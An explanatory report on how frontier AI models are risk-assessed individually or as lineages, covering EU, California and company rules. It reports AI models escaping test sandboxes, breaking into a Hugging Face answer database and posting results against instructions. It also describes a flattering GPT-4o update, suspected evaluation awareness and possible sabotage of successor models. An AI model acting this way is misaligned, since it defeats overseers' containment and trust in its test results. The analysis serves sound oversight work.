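# Assessing the public safety risks of AI models one at a time or as a lineage

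## What a model risk assessment is and what it decides

In a model risk assessment, an assessor judges how likely an AI model is to contribute to serious harm, how bad that harm could be, and what should be done about it. The assessor is usually the company that built the model, sometimes working with outside testers or a government institute. Most of the work happens shortly before release, when the company can still withhold the model or limit who can use it.

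An assessor can test a model by itself and compare the results with limits fixed in advance. Alternatively, the assessor can treat the model as the newest in a line of related models, and also use facts about the older models and the direction of change as evidence. This choice now matters in practice because a leading developer may release several models within half a year, and fully assessing each one takes a lot of work.

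### How developers build a model and its successors

Most of these models are large language models. They are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is unrefined. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, until it follows instructions, works through problems and refuses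 some requests.

Before release, the developer adds other software around the model, such as a chat window, web access and filters that catch dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface and a set of tools. Safeguards can be in the model's weights, like refusals learned in training, or outside them, like filters.

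Developers rarely build a new model without using an earlier one. A developer can train the existing weights further, so that abilities accumulate over successive rounds without another full pre-training run. It can also train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. Even if it pre-trains a new model from scratch, it may use an older model to write part of the training data or grade the new model's practice answers.

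### Versions, families, lineages and series

People use several terms for groups of related models, often loosely, and an invented example helps distinguish these terms. Suppose a developer called Aldermoor makes five releases over twenty months.

| Release | Month | How Aldermoor built it |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | 0 | New pre-training run, then post-training |
| Heron 1.5 | 6 | More post-training on Heron 1's weights |
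| Heron 2 | 14 | New pre-training run; Heron 1.5 wrote some of the data and graded practice answers |
| Heron 2 Mini | 14 | Smaller model that learned from Heron 2's answers |
| Osprey | 20 | New pre-training run by a separate team, with nothing from any Heron |

Aldermoor offers Heron 2 in two forms. The public gets one with a filter that blocks requests for attack code, and vetted security firms get the same weights without the filter. Each form is a *model version*. A change to a model's weights, safeguards, tools or settings makes a different version, even if the law doesn't count it as a separate model. Real developers do this too. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable was for general use and had extra safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos had the relevant safeguards lifted and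 went to a small number of trusted partners.

A *model family* is a set of models that the developer builds or names as related. Heron 2 and Heron 2 Mini are an obvious one. Since naming is up to the developer, families can also run through time: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 and the latest member of a "Sonnet family". (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a release to describe the model's tests and safeguards.)

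A *lineage* is defined more strictly, as a chain in which the developer builds later models from the weights, data, outputs or judgements of earlier ones. All four Herons belong to one lineage because the developer built Heron 1.5 from Heron 1's weights, trained Heron 2 using Heron 1.5's writing and grading, and trained the Mini on Heron 2's answers. Osprey comes from the same company but is not part of this lineage.

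A *series* is any set of models that someone arranges by date for comparison, whether or not one descends from another. Heron 1, Heron 2 and Osprey form a series, and an analyst can plot their scores on one hacking test to see the trend. But Osprey does not descend from Heron 1, so it cannot have inherited a flaw that Heron 1 picked up in training. A series may therefore show a trend where there is no inheritance.

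### From threat model to decision

A model risk assessment covers severe harms to the public, mainly from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Many company policies also cover models that could automate AI research, because such models might bring on the other dangers sooner.

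An assessment starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen that covers who would attempt it, what they would need, and at which steps a model could help. The developer uses it to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares twelve policies, including OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry once it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give.

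The next step is testing. Some tests are fixed sets of tasks. For example, Anthropic had Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, look for 1,829 publicly known software flaws. It found 89.6% of them, while a sister model, Opus 5.5, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Other tests are open-ended, such as red-teaming, in which experts act as attackers to find weaknesses.

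Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that it is a mistake to treat a model's capability score as its risk. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the score is only one input to that estimate.

Some made-up numbers for Heron 2 show the gap. Say that ten small groups a year attempt a biological attack. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success unaided, and a 1 in 200 chance with Heron 2's full help. The expected number of successful attacks per year is then:

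- without the model, 10 × 0.001 = 0.01
- with the model open to all ten groups, 10 × 0.005 = 0.05
- with safeguards that stop nine of the ten from getting help, (9 × 0.001) + (1 × 0.005) = 0.014

Heron 2 has the same biology test score in the last two cases, but the risk differs by a factor of more than three. The risk would also change if the number of groups changed, and none of these figures includes how many people an attack would kill. In practice, Touzet and colleagues found that public attempts to estimate AI risk are largely limited to measuring capabilities, which leaves the rest of the calculation to judgement.

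The developer then has to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. All twelve policies in METR's comparison commit the company to safeguards on deployment, and nine set conditions under which it would halt a release. The evidence may be inconclusive. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 widely with deliberately cautious safeguards, which sometimes caught harmless requests and were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues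 knew of no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

### An idea from 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential proposal to tie release rules to a model's own assessed risk. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They were worried about models with capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and proposed that a risk assessment should determine whether and how a developer may deploy each one.

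The scheme had four levels. A chatbot that can answer school biology questions poses no severe risk and needs no extra restrictions. An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person does, but has no new insights, might leave assessors unsure of its risk. Its developer would watch it carefully and keep the weights from high-risk parties, and after perhaps twelve months without bad news the model could move to the safest level. An assistant that helps to design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, may be released only with strong guardrails, such as identity checks on users. A system that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not be released, and its developer could consider deleting it.

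The levels apply to one model at a time, but Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that developers avoid large jumps in capability between generations. They said a standard could define a jump by how far a new model's training computation exceeds that of the most compute-intensive model "known to be safe", which requires an earlier model for comparison. Laws and company policies have since adopted parts of the paper's approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they set and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to define tiers of risk.

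### Three questions in one document

A modern system card tends to address three easily confused questions: whether the model is acceptable to release, how it differs from the last one, and where the series is heading. Aldermoor might find that Heron 2 is below every threshold, that it is much better at hacking than Heron 1.5, and that another improvement of the same size would cross a threshold. Only the first finding determines whether Aldermoor may release Heron 2 now.

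A developer can judge a model acceptable and still find it riskier than its predecessors. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model itself acting against its developer's intentions, but that the risk was higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic bases its judgment of acceptability partly on a comparison. It reports that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. That judgment can be no more reliable than the earlier assessment of Fable 5.

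The biology results for Mythos 5.2 are a harder case. Expert teams used the model on research problems, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what number would have changed it. His complaint seems fair, because the figures show much more about how the new model differs from the old one than about how close it is to the threshold.

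Anthropic's tests of whether models break out of a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, give an example of a trend across a series of models. The company deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The fall may reflect steady improvement, but some of it could come from the model recognising the test, because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was under evaluation more often than other recent Claude models did.

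Evidence from outside a model's own tests can also change the release judgement. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed this to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It had already discussed those incidents in its August Risk Report, a periodic report on all its covered models together.

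### Two meanings of "standalone"

In a *standalone assessment*, the assessor judges one model's risk against a fixed limit, using only evidence about that model. The opposite is a *trend-based assessment*, in which the assessor judges risk from how a measured quantity changes across a series of models. An assessor who tests Heron 2 thoroughly but ignores everything known about Heron 1.5 is doing a standalone assessment.

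The word can also mean testing a model apart from the product it runs in, the people who use it and the safeguards around it. Bengio and colleagues warn against relying on such tests, because results from before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. They cite a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same as more reliable models on standard benchmarks. Studying earlier models would not solve this problem, since an assessor could test a whole lineage only in the laboratory. An assessor could also study a model in its real setting without knowing anything about its predecessors. That setting can include other models. Help Net Security reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a request, the user gets a reply from Opus 4.8 if the subject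 is cybersecurity and from Opus 5 if it is biology, so testing Fable's weights alone would miss part of what the public uses.

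## Deciding which versions count as the model

Before anyone can assess Heron 2, someone has to decide what the name covers. It could mean one set of weights, those weights behind the public filter, or every form that Aldermoor sells under the name. These can differ a lot in risk, and no technical fact determines which one is the model. People define the model differently because they use the definition for different purposes. A regulator mostly wants to know which company owes which documents, while a tester wants to know whether a result from one version will hold for another.

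### One pre-training run, one model

The most detailed official answer is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the European Union's AI Act. Under the Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers generally have to document their models. If a model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications.

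The risk duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, so the Commission sets out in paragraphs 22 to 24 when a lifecycle begins and what it includes. It acknowledges that a model's boundaries are hard to draw, because developers compress models, merge them and train new ones on the answers of existing ones, and it therefore interprets "model" broadly. The lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run that builds general abilities, and small experiments before that run do not count. Anything the provider later develops from the run, or has someone else develop on its behalf, is part of the same model, both before and after release.

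By this count, Heron 1 and Heron 1.5 are one model because they share a pre-training run. Heron 2 had its own run, so it is a different model in the same lineage. A lineage can therefore contain several models, each of which can have several named releases. Outsiders often can't count the models in a lineage, because a version number doesn't show whether the company did a new pre-training run.

Aldermoor would still have to assess Heron 1.5. Under paragraph 24, a provider must keep its documentation up to date for the whole lifecycle and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at intervals and before key decisions. But further training by the provider itself, however extensive, does not create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier draft, says this was a deliberate clarification and that the one-third threshold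 for creating a new model, explained below, applies only to outside firms. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) is less definite. It advises providers, too, to consider whether their changes are significant enough to create a new model. The wording of paragraph 23 favours Orrick's reading.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. It can also amend or withdraw the guidelines, and it is not entirely clear whether it already has. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. In May 2026, the Commission's own page for the guidelines still gave the date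 as 18 July 2025 and showed no revision. The Mayer Brown update also gives the same threshold as the 2025 text for a model to count as general-purpose, 10^23 operations. The 2026 dates therefore seem more likely to be mistakes than evidence of a new version.

### All versions for risk, one version for comparison

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that covers models posing systemic risk. Under its glossary, one model can have many versions, fine-tuned for different purposes or fitted with different tools or safeguards. When a signatory assesses risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. The term refers to a single version when a signatory compares models.

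Which meaning to use depends on the task. Harm can come through any version, so an assessor who looks at only one may miss the dangerous one. A comparison, however, needs one set of scores for each model, and those scores depend on the version tested. In Anthropic's tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), Mythos 5 scored far ahead of the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, because its filters detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8 to answer. The claim that the new model is no better at hacking than Opus 4.8 is therefore true only of Fable 5.

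The guidelines and the Code complement each other fairly well. The guidelines define which versions count as the same model, and the Code identifies which of those versions need attention. Signatories must also describe each version they release or use, including how the versions differ in safeguards and risk.

### When another firm changes the model

Other rules apply when someone other than the provider modifies a model, as anyone with the skills can do once a developer publishes the weights. The European Commission didn't want every small adaptation to carry a provider's duties, so it considers an outside firm the provider of a modified model only if the firm has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the firm's own training used more than a third as many computing operations as the original model's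 training.

Take a base model trained with 3×10^25 operations. A third of that is 10^25. If another firm fine-tunes the model with 5×10^23 operations, it has used a twentieth of that amount and does not become a provider. Other cases come out differently:

| Who trains the base further | Operations used | Line to cross | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firm | 5×10^23 | 10^25 | No new provider |
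| Outside firm | 1.2×10^25 | 10^25 | Firm becomes provider of a new model |
| Outside firm that cannot learn or estimate the base's figure | 5×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | Firm becomes provider of a new model |
| Original provider | 1.2×10^25 | None | Same model |

The third row is odd because the firm would have stayed below the line if it had known how much computing went into the model. When a firm has no way to know that figure for a model with systemic risk, the Commission uses the Act's 10^25 threshold in its place and takes a third of that.

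If an outside firm's changes to a model that already poses systemic risk exceed the modification threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk, and the firm must notify the Commission. It isn't always obvious who modified a model. A customer may fine-tune a model through the developer's interface without holding the weights, and the Commission decides such situations case by case, based partly on who controls the weights. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a report on official guidance from 2026, likewise describes responsibility as depending on both the degree of modification and operational control.

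The rule looks weakest for fine-tuning that uses little computing. The computing for a training run grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of data. Suppose the base model learned from 20 trillion words, and a small firm trains it further on 20 million. The firm uses about a millionth of the original computing, or 3×10^19 operations, which is less than 1/300,000 of the rule's threshold. Yet 20 million words can be more than enough to train away a model's refusals. Suppose Aldermoor had published Heron 2's weights and relied on refusals to stop nine of the ten groups in the earlier calculation. Fine-tuning that removed the refusals would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 0.014 a year to 0.05, and the rule would not count the firm as a new provider.

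In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, tuning models to sound warm made them less reliable. Such tuning probably takes far less than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

The Commission has a partial answer. It justifies the line by saying that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will affect the risk, which suggests that it expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Code supports this reading by requiring signatories to test whether their safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks, and to work at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Ideally, then, Aldermoor will have measured what Heron 2 can do without its refusals before another firm removes them. Those measurements are less useful if the other firm has data that Aldermoor never had, such as unpublished laboratory results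 on a pathogen.

The one-third figure is also only "indicative" in the guidelines, and the underlying test is still whether the change is significant. The European Commission could in theory apply that test to a small but dangerous modification, but few firms will expect it to, because the Commission's own FAQ presents the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider and says that most fine-tuning will fall below it. The rule is a tolerable way to decide who files documents but a poor way to decide whether a modified model needs testing, because a modification that takes very little computing can change the risk a lot. California's law uses the looser idea of a "substantially modified" version instead of a figure of this kind.

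### Changes that leave the name alone

Most changes to a model come from its developer. Many don't change the model's name, and some don't change its weights.

Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained to follow instructions without refusing. Under the Code, this version counts as part of the model even if no customer ever gets it, because it shows what the model could do if its refusals failed. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign, the fully trained model refused. The refusal alone would not have shown whether the model could run one. The helpful-only version tried and fell well below the ability needed to run a campaign autonomously, which is much better evidence of what the model can do.

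**Added tools.** A test score measures a model together with its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and keeps it on task. The effect of scaffolding also varies between models. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with helpful extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it with a minimal setup that let it see the screen. So an assessor can't assume that a tool that did little for one model will do little for its successor. Under the Code, signatories address this by testing with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those they expect in use.

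OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but spends more computing on each answer. OpenAI tested Pro separately only in some areas, so much of the case for its safety depends on results for GPT-5.5. This is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a model refuses a plain request for a nerve agent recipe, where extra computing probably makes little difference.

Extra computing while a model runs can make a large difference on tasks where the model can check its own success. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of writing a working exploit in one attempt. If a setting that uses more computing makes ten independent attempts and keeps any that works, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the gain would usually be smaller. A developer that tests only the setting with less computing should still explain,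 risk by risk, why the result applies to the other. Under the Code, a material change in ability is a reason to update a model's report, whether it comes from extra computing or further training.

Quantising a model means storing its weights as less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This takes little or no training, so an outside firm can do it and stay well below the one-third threshold. A provider's own quantised version is the same model under paragraph 23. Since quantising usually makes a model slightly less capable, the original's capability scores are a sensible upper estimate. Its safeguard results are less reliable to reuse because quantising may weaken refusals more than capabilities, and cheaper hardware lets more people run the model.

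**Distillation.** Heron 2 Mini, which was trained on Heron 2's answers, is harder to classify. If it counts as something Aldermoor developed from Heron 2's pre-training run, it is the same model and has the same duties. If it had a large pre-training run of its own, it is a new model, and whether the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk depends on how much computing is counted. Suppose Heron 2 took 3×10^25 operations, the Mini's own training took 4×10^24, and generating Heron 2's unpublished answers for it took another 10^24. Under the annex to its guidelines, the Commission counts the computing used to generate private training data but not the computing used to train the model that generated it. The Mini's total is therefore 5×10^24, half the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, even if it learned most of what makes Heron 2 dangerous. The Commission could still designate it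 as a systemic-risk model on other grounds.

**Merged or reused weights.** A developer can combine the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, or start training from existing weights. In both cases, the Commission counts the computing behind all the weights. If a firm takes an open model that needed 7×10^24 operations and trains it with another 4×10^24, the total is 1.1×10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk even though neither part is on its own. The Commission gives much less importance to what one model learns from another's answers, although a model can inherit dangerous traits either way.

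### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

The clearest current example of one model with two names is the pair Anthropic released in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable again has the stronger safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Both have an optional fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times faster. Two safeguard settings and two speeds make four versions, before counting differences in tools or system prompts (standing instructions given to the model before a user's request). No assessor can test every combination, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

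Under the Commission's guidelines, Mythos and Fable are one model. Both versions count in a risk assessment under the Code, Mythos because it has fewer safeguards and Fable because so many people use it. An assessor would have to examine Mythos to learn what the weights can do and Fable to learn whether its filters work, and those filters are the reason Anthropic can offer the model to everyone.

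Who can use each version also matters. According to Help Net Security, Claude Enterprise customers outside Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. An assessment that counted only verified organisations as potential users would therefore understate how many people have access to Mythos. How much this adds to the risk depends on what the product lets customers do with the model, since scanning their own code is more limited than open-ended use.

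Filters can also change between releases. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The company considers the safeguards as robust as before. That could be true if the new filters make fewer mistakes on harmless requests, but testers would have to attack the filters to establish it, because a count of blocks isn't enough. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model before release, but such tests are better evidence about the weights that both versions share than about Fable's filters.

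### Matching the tested version to the released one

An assessment supports a release only to the extent that the tested version resembles the one people will use. Versions can perform differently even when they have the same weights. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the previous Fable and Mythos models, both numbered 5.1, have identical weights, yet Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The gap came from cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks.

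According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests for the 5.1 pair ran on the fallback model that answers when Fable's filters are triggered. A test of Fable's weights alone would not have covered that model.

Users may not know which version they have. In July 2026, paddo writes, many people were convinced that Fable 5 had become less capable. Outside testers found that the weights hadn't changed, but a filter was quietly passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A system prompt can also affect safety. Anthropic found that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better there than it did for developers who accessed it directly without a system prompt. A result from claude.ai therefore doesn't cover those developers' products.

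How closely the tested version must match the released one depends on the purpose of the test. To find the limit of a model's abilities, an assessor should test a version at least as strong as anything the developer will release, with the fewest safeguards and the best tools. If that version falls below a threshold, weaker ones very probably do too, but a weak version's low score doesn't show that a stronger version would also score low. To test whether safeguards work, the assessor needs the released version itself, including its filters, prompts and fallback models.

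This shortcut doesn't work for assessing how a model behaves, because a weaker model may behave worse. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's sandbox test, the smaller Sonnet 5.5 broke the limits in 5.1% of scenarios, more often than Mythos 5.2 did.

The tested and released versions can also differ because of timing. If Aldermoor gives outside testers a copy of Heron 2 and then trains it for three more weeks, their report describes a version that nobody will use. Their findings may still hold, but Aldermoor has to show that they do, for instance by repeating a sample of the tests on the final weights. Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case must complete a new assessment before making the change available.

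### What a scope statement should record

An assessor can easily avoid most of these problems by writing down at the start what the assessment covers. The table is a checklist, filled in for Heron 2.

| Item to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Weights and the pre-training run behind them | Final Heron 2 weights, month 14, from Aldermoor's second large run |
| Every version on release, and who can use it | Filtered version for the public; unfiltered version for vetted security firms |
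| Safeguards, system prompts and fallback models in each | Attack-code filter on the public version; no fallback model |
| Tools and highest computing setting | Web access and code execution; up to ten parallel attempts per answer |
| Version used in each test | Hacking ability: unfiltered, all tools, highest setting. Filter strength: public version as released |
| Differences between tested and released versions | Biology tests used weights from three weeks earlier; testers repeated a fifth of them on the final weights |
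| Versions left out, with the reason | Heron 2 Mini, which has its own assessment |
| Changes that others could make | Customers can fine-tune through Aldermoor's interface; weights not published |
| Changes that would put a version outside this assessment | Further training, new tools, weaker filters or a higher computing limit |

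## Deciding when to assess and how many models a report covers

The last row of Heron 2's scope statement lists changes that would put a version outside the assessment. Aldermoor makes such changes all the time, so it also needs a rule for when the next assessment starts. The rule has to start assessments often enough that people don't use models nobody has examined, but not so often that testers are always rushed.

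A *trigger* is a condition that calls for a new assessment. A developer can assess at each release, after a set amount of change, or at fixed intervals. Suppose the computing used to train Heron 2 passes four times Heron 1's total in month 10, Aldermoor's staff start using Heron 2 in month 12, and Osprey takes about as much computing to train as Heron 2. The table shows the month in which each schedule leads to an assessment.

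| Model and release month | At each release | At every fourfold rise in computing | Released models, every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heron 1.5 (6) | 6 | Never | 6 |
| Heron 2 (14) | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Heron 2 Mini (14) | 14 | Never | 18 |
| Osprey (20) | 20 | Never | 24 |

Only the computing rule triggers an assessment of Heron 2 before the staff start using it. But it doesn't trigger one for Heron 1.5, whose improvements came from post-training that took little computing, or for Osprey, the model Aldermoor knows least about. The six-month rule eventually covers every model and allows one report to cover both Heron 2 and the Mini, but by then the public has had both for four months.

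The first company policies scheduled tests largely by growth in computing. In 2023, Anthropic promised tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computing used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first framework called for tests after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's after every sixfold increase or every three months of fine-tuning progress. The idea was that abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing, so each test gives some assurance until the next.

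Anthropic had trouble making this work. It intended its tests to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that it hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that it could not confidently predict a margin with its techniques anyway. Developers also began to get more of their improvements after pre-training. OpenAI responded in 2025 by planning automated tests, backed by some deeper reviews, for models it updates without full retraining, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

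### What the current rules require

The EU's Code of Practice combines all three schedules. During development, signatories run light tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify. The trigger points can depend on elapsed time, the amount of computing used in training, the stage of development, or how many people have access. Signatories must complete the full process of assessing and reducing risk before they put the model on the market.

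After that, Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the model's report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, such as new tools or a serious incident. A signatory also sends the EU's AI Office an updated report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The exceptions are models that haven't changed, models that a stronger one will follow within a month, and models similar to one already shown to be safe.

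The six-month rule looks like a sensible backstop because it applies whether or not a company has noticed that its own argument has failed. A company may be slow to notice, especially if noticing would delay a product.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is simpler. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The law counts a model as "frontier" if its training used more than 10^26 operations, and a developer as "large" if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or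 on another reasonable schedule.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company assesses a new frontier model before first deploying it externally. It assesses later versions of the model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and stops once it has retired the model or deployed a more capable one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, changes such as opening a model to fine-tuning, and small updates that unexpectedly improve a model. For the top capability level, "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for assessment throughout a model's life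 and lists "insights from other deployed models" as a source of evidence.

All these rules depend a good deal on how the developer describes what it is doing, and two cases from April 2025 show how that can go wrong.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published a day later, applies to "every frontier model", and the company decides which models qualify. The explanation had some merit, because OpenAI's o-series models were better at hard reasoning. But a model can behave worse than its predecessor without being more capable. Within days of the release, the researcher Owain Evans reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code.

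The other case was an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April OpenAI released a version that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. By its own account, OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the company went ahead. It hadn't announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

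A stricter trigger would have helped with GPT-4.1, where the public got no assessment at release. It would have done little for GPT-4o, because OpenAI assessed that model on time but measured the wrong things. Flattery isn't one of the severe risks that these frameworks cover, but the same thing could happen with a more dangerous trait, because a developer that expects a small change will probably run only the tests meant for one.

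### The Hugging Face incident

The events of July 2026 made it hard to defend the assumption behind release-based schedules, which is that a model's risk to the public begins when the model is released.

OpenAI was using an isolated environment to test the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, without its guardrails, and of a more capable unreleased model. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the models escaped from the environment and broke into a database containing the test's answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A day before disclosing this, OpenAI had reported that another unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub, against instructions to keep them private.

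No release had taken place, so a rule that starts at release would not have applied. A rule requiring tests before release would not have prevented the harm either, because the harm happened during such a test. To build strong enough containment, the developer needs some idea of how well a model can hack before it runs the first hacking test. At that point it has no results for the new model, and most of the available evidence comes from the model's predecessors. This is a good argument for assessing models as a lineage, even if doing so saves no effort.

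In its August response, OpenAI used an older model, Sol, as the threshold for new monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for models at least as capable as Sol, the monitoring covers every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation involving tools.

Unreleased models can endanger the public in other ways. An employee could misuse a version without safeguards, or an outsider could steal the weights. A model that writes code for its successors could also sabotage them, and companies now rely on models for much of this work. Transformer reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code.

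The law offers little help here. Companies file their SB 53 summaries on internal use privately, because a requirement to publish them was dropped after industry opposition. Transformer explains that a single science adviser reviews the summaries, the state can't order a company to change anything, and the law sets no minimum standard for the practices they describe. Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, argued that the Hugging Face incident apparently wasn't reportable under SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

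In November, California's attorney general did sue OpenAI over the incident, but under much older kinds of law. The complaint alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety and counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified the same challenge and that the company had worked extensively and openly to address it.

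### OpenAI's reviews by stage

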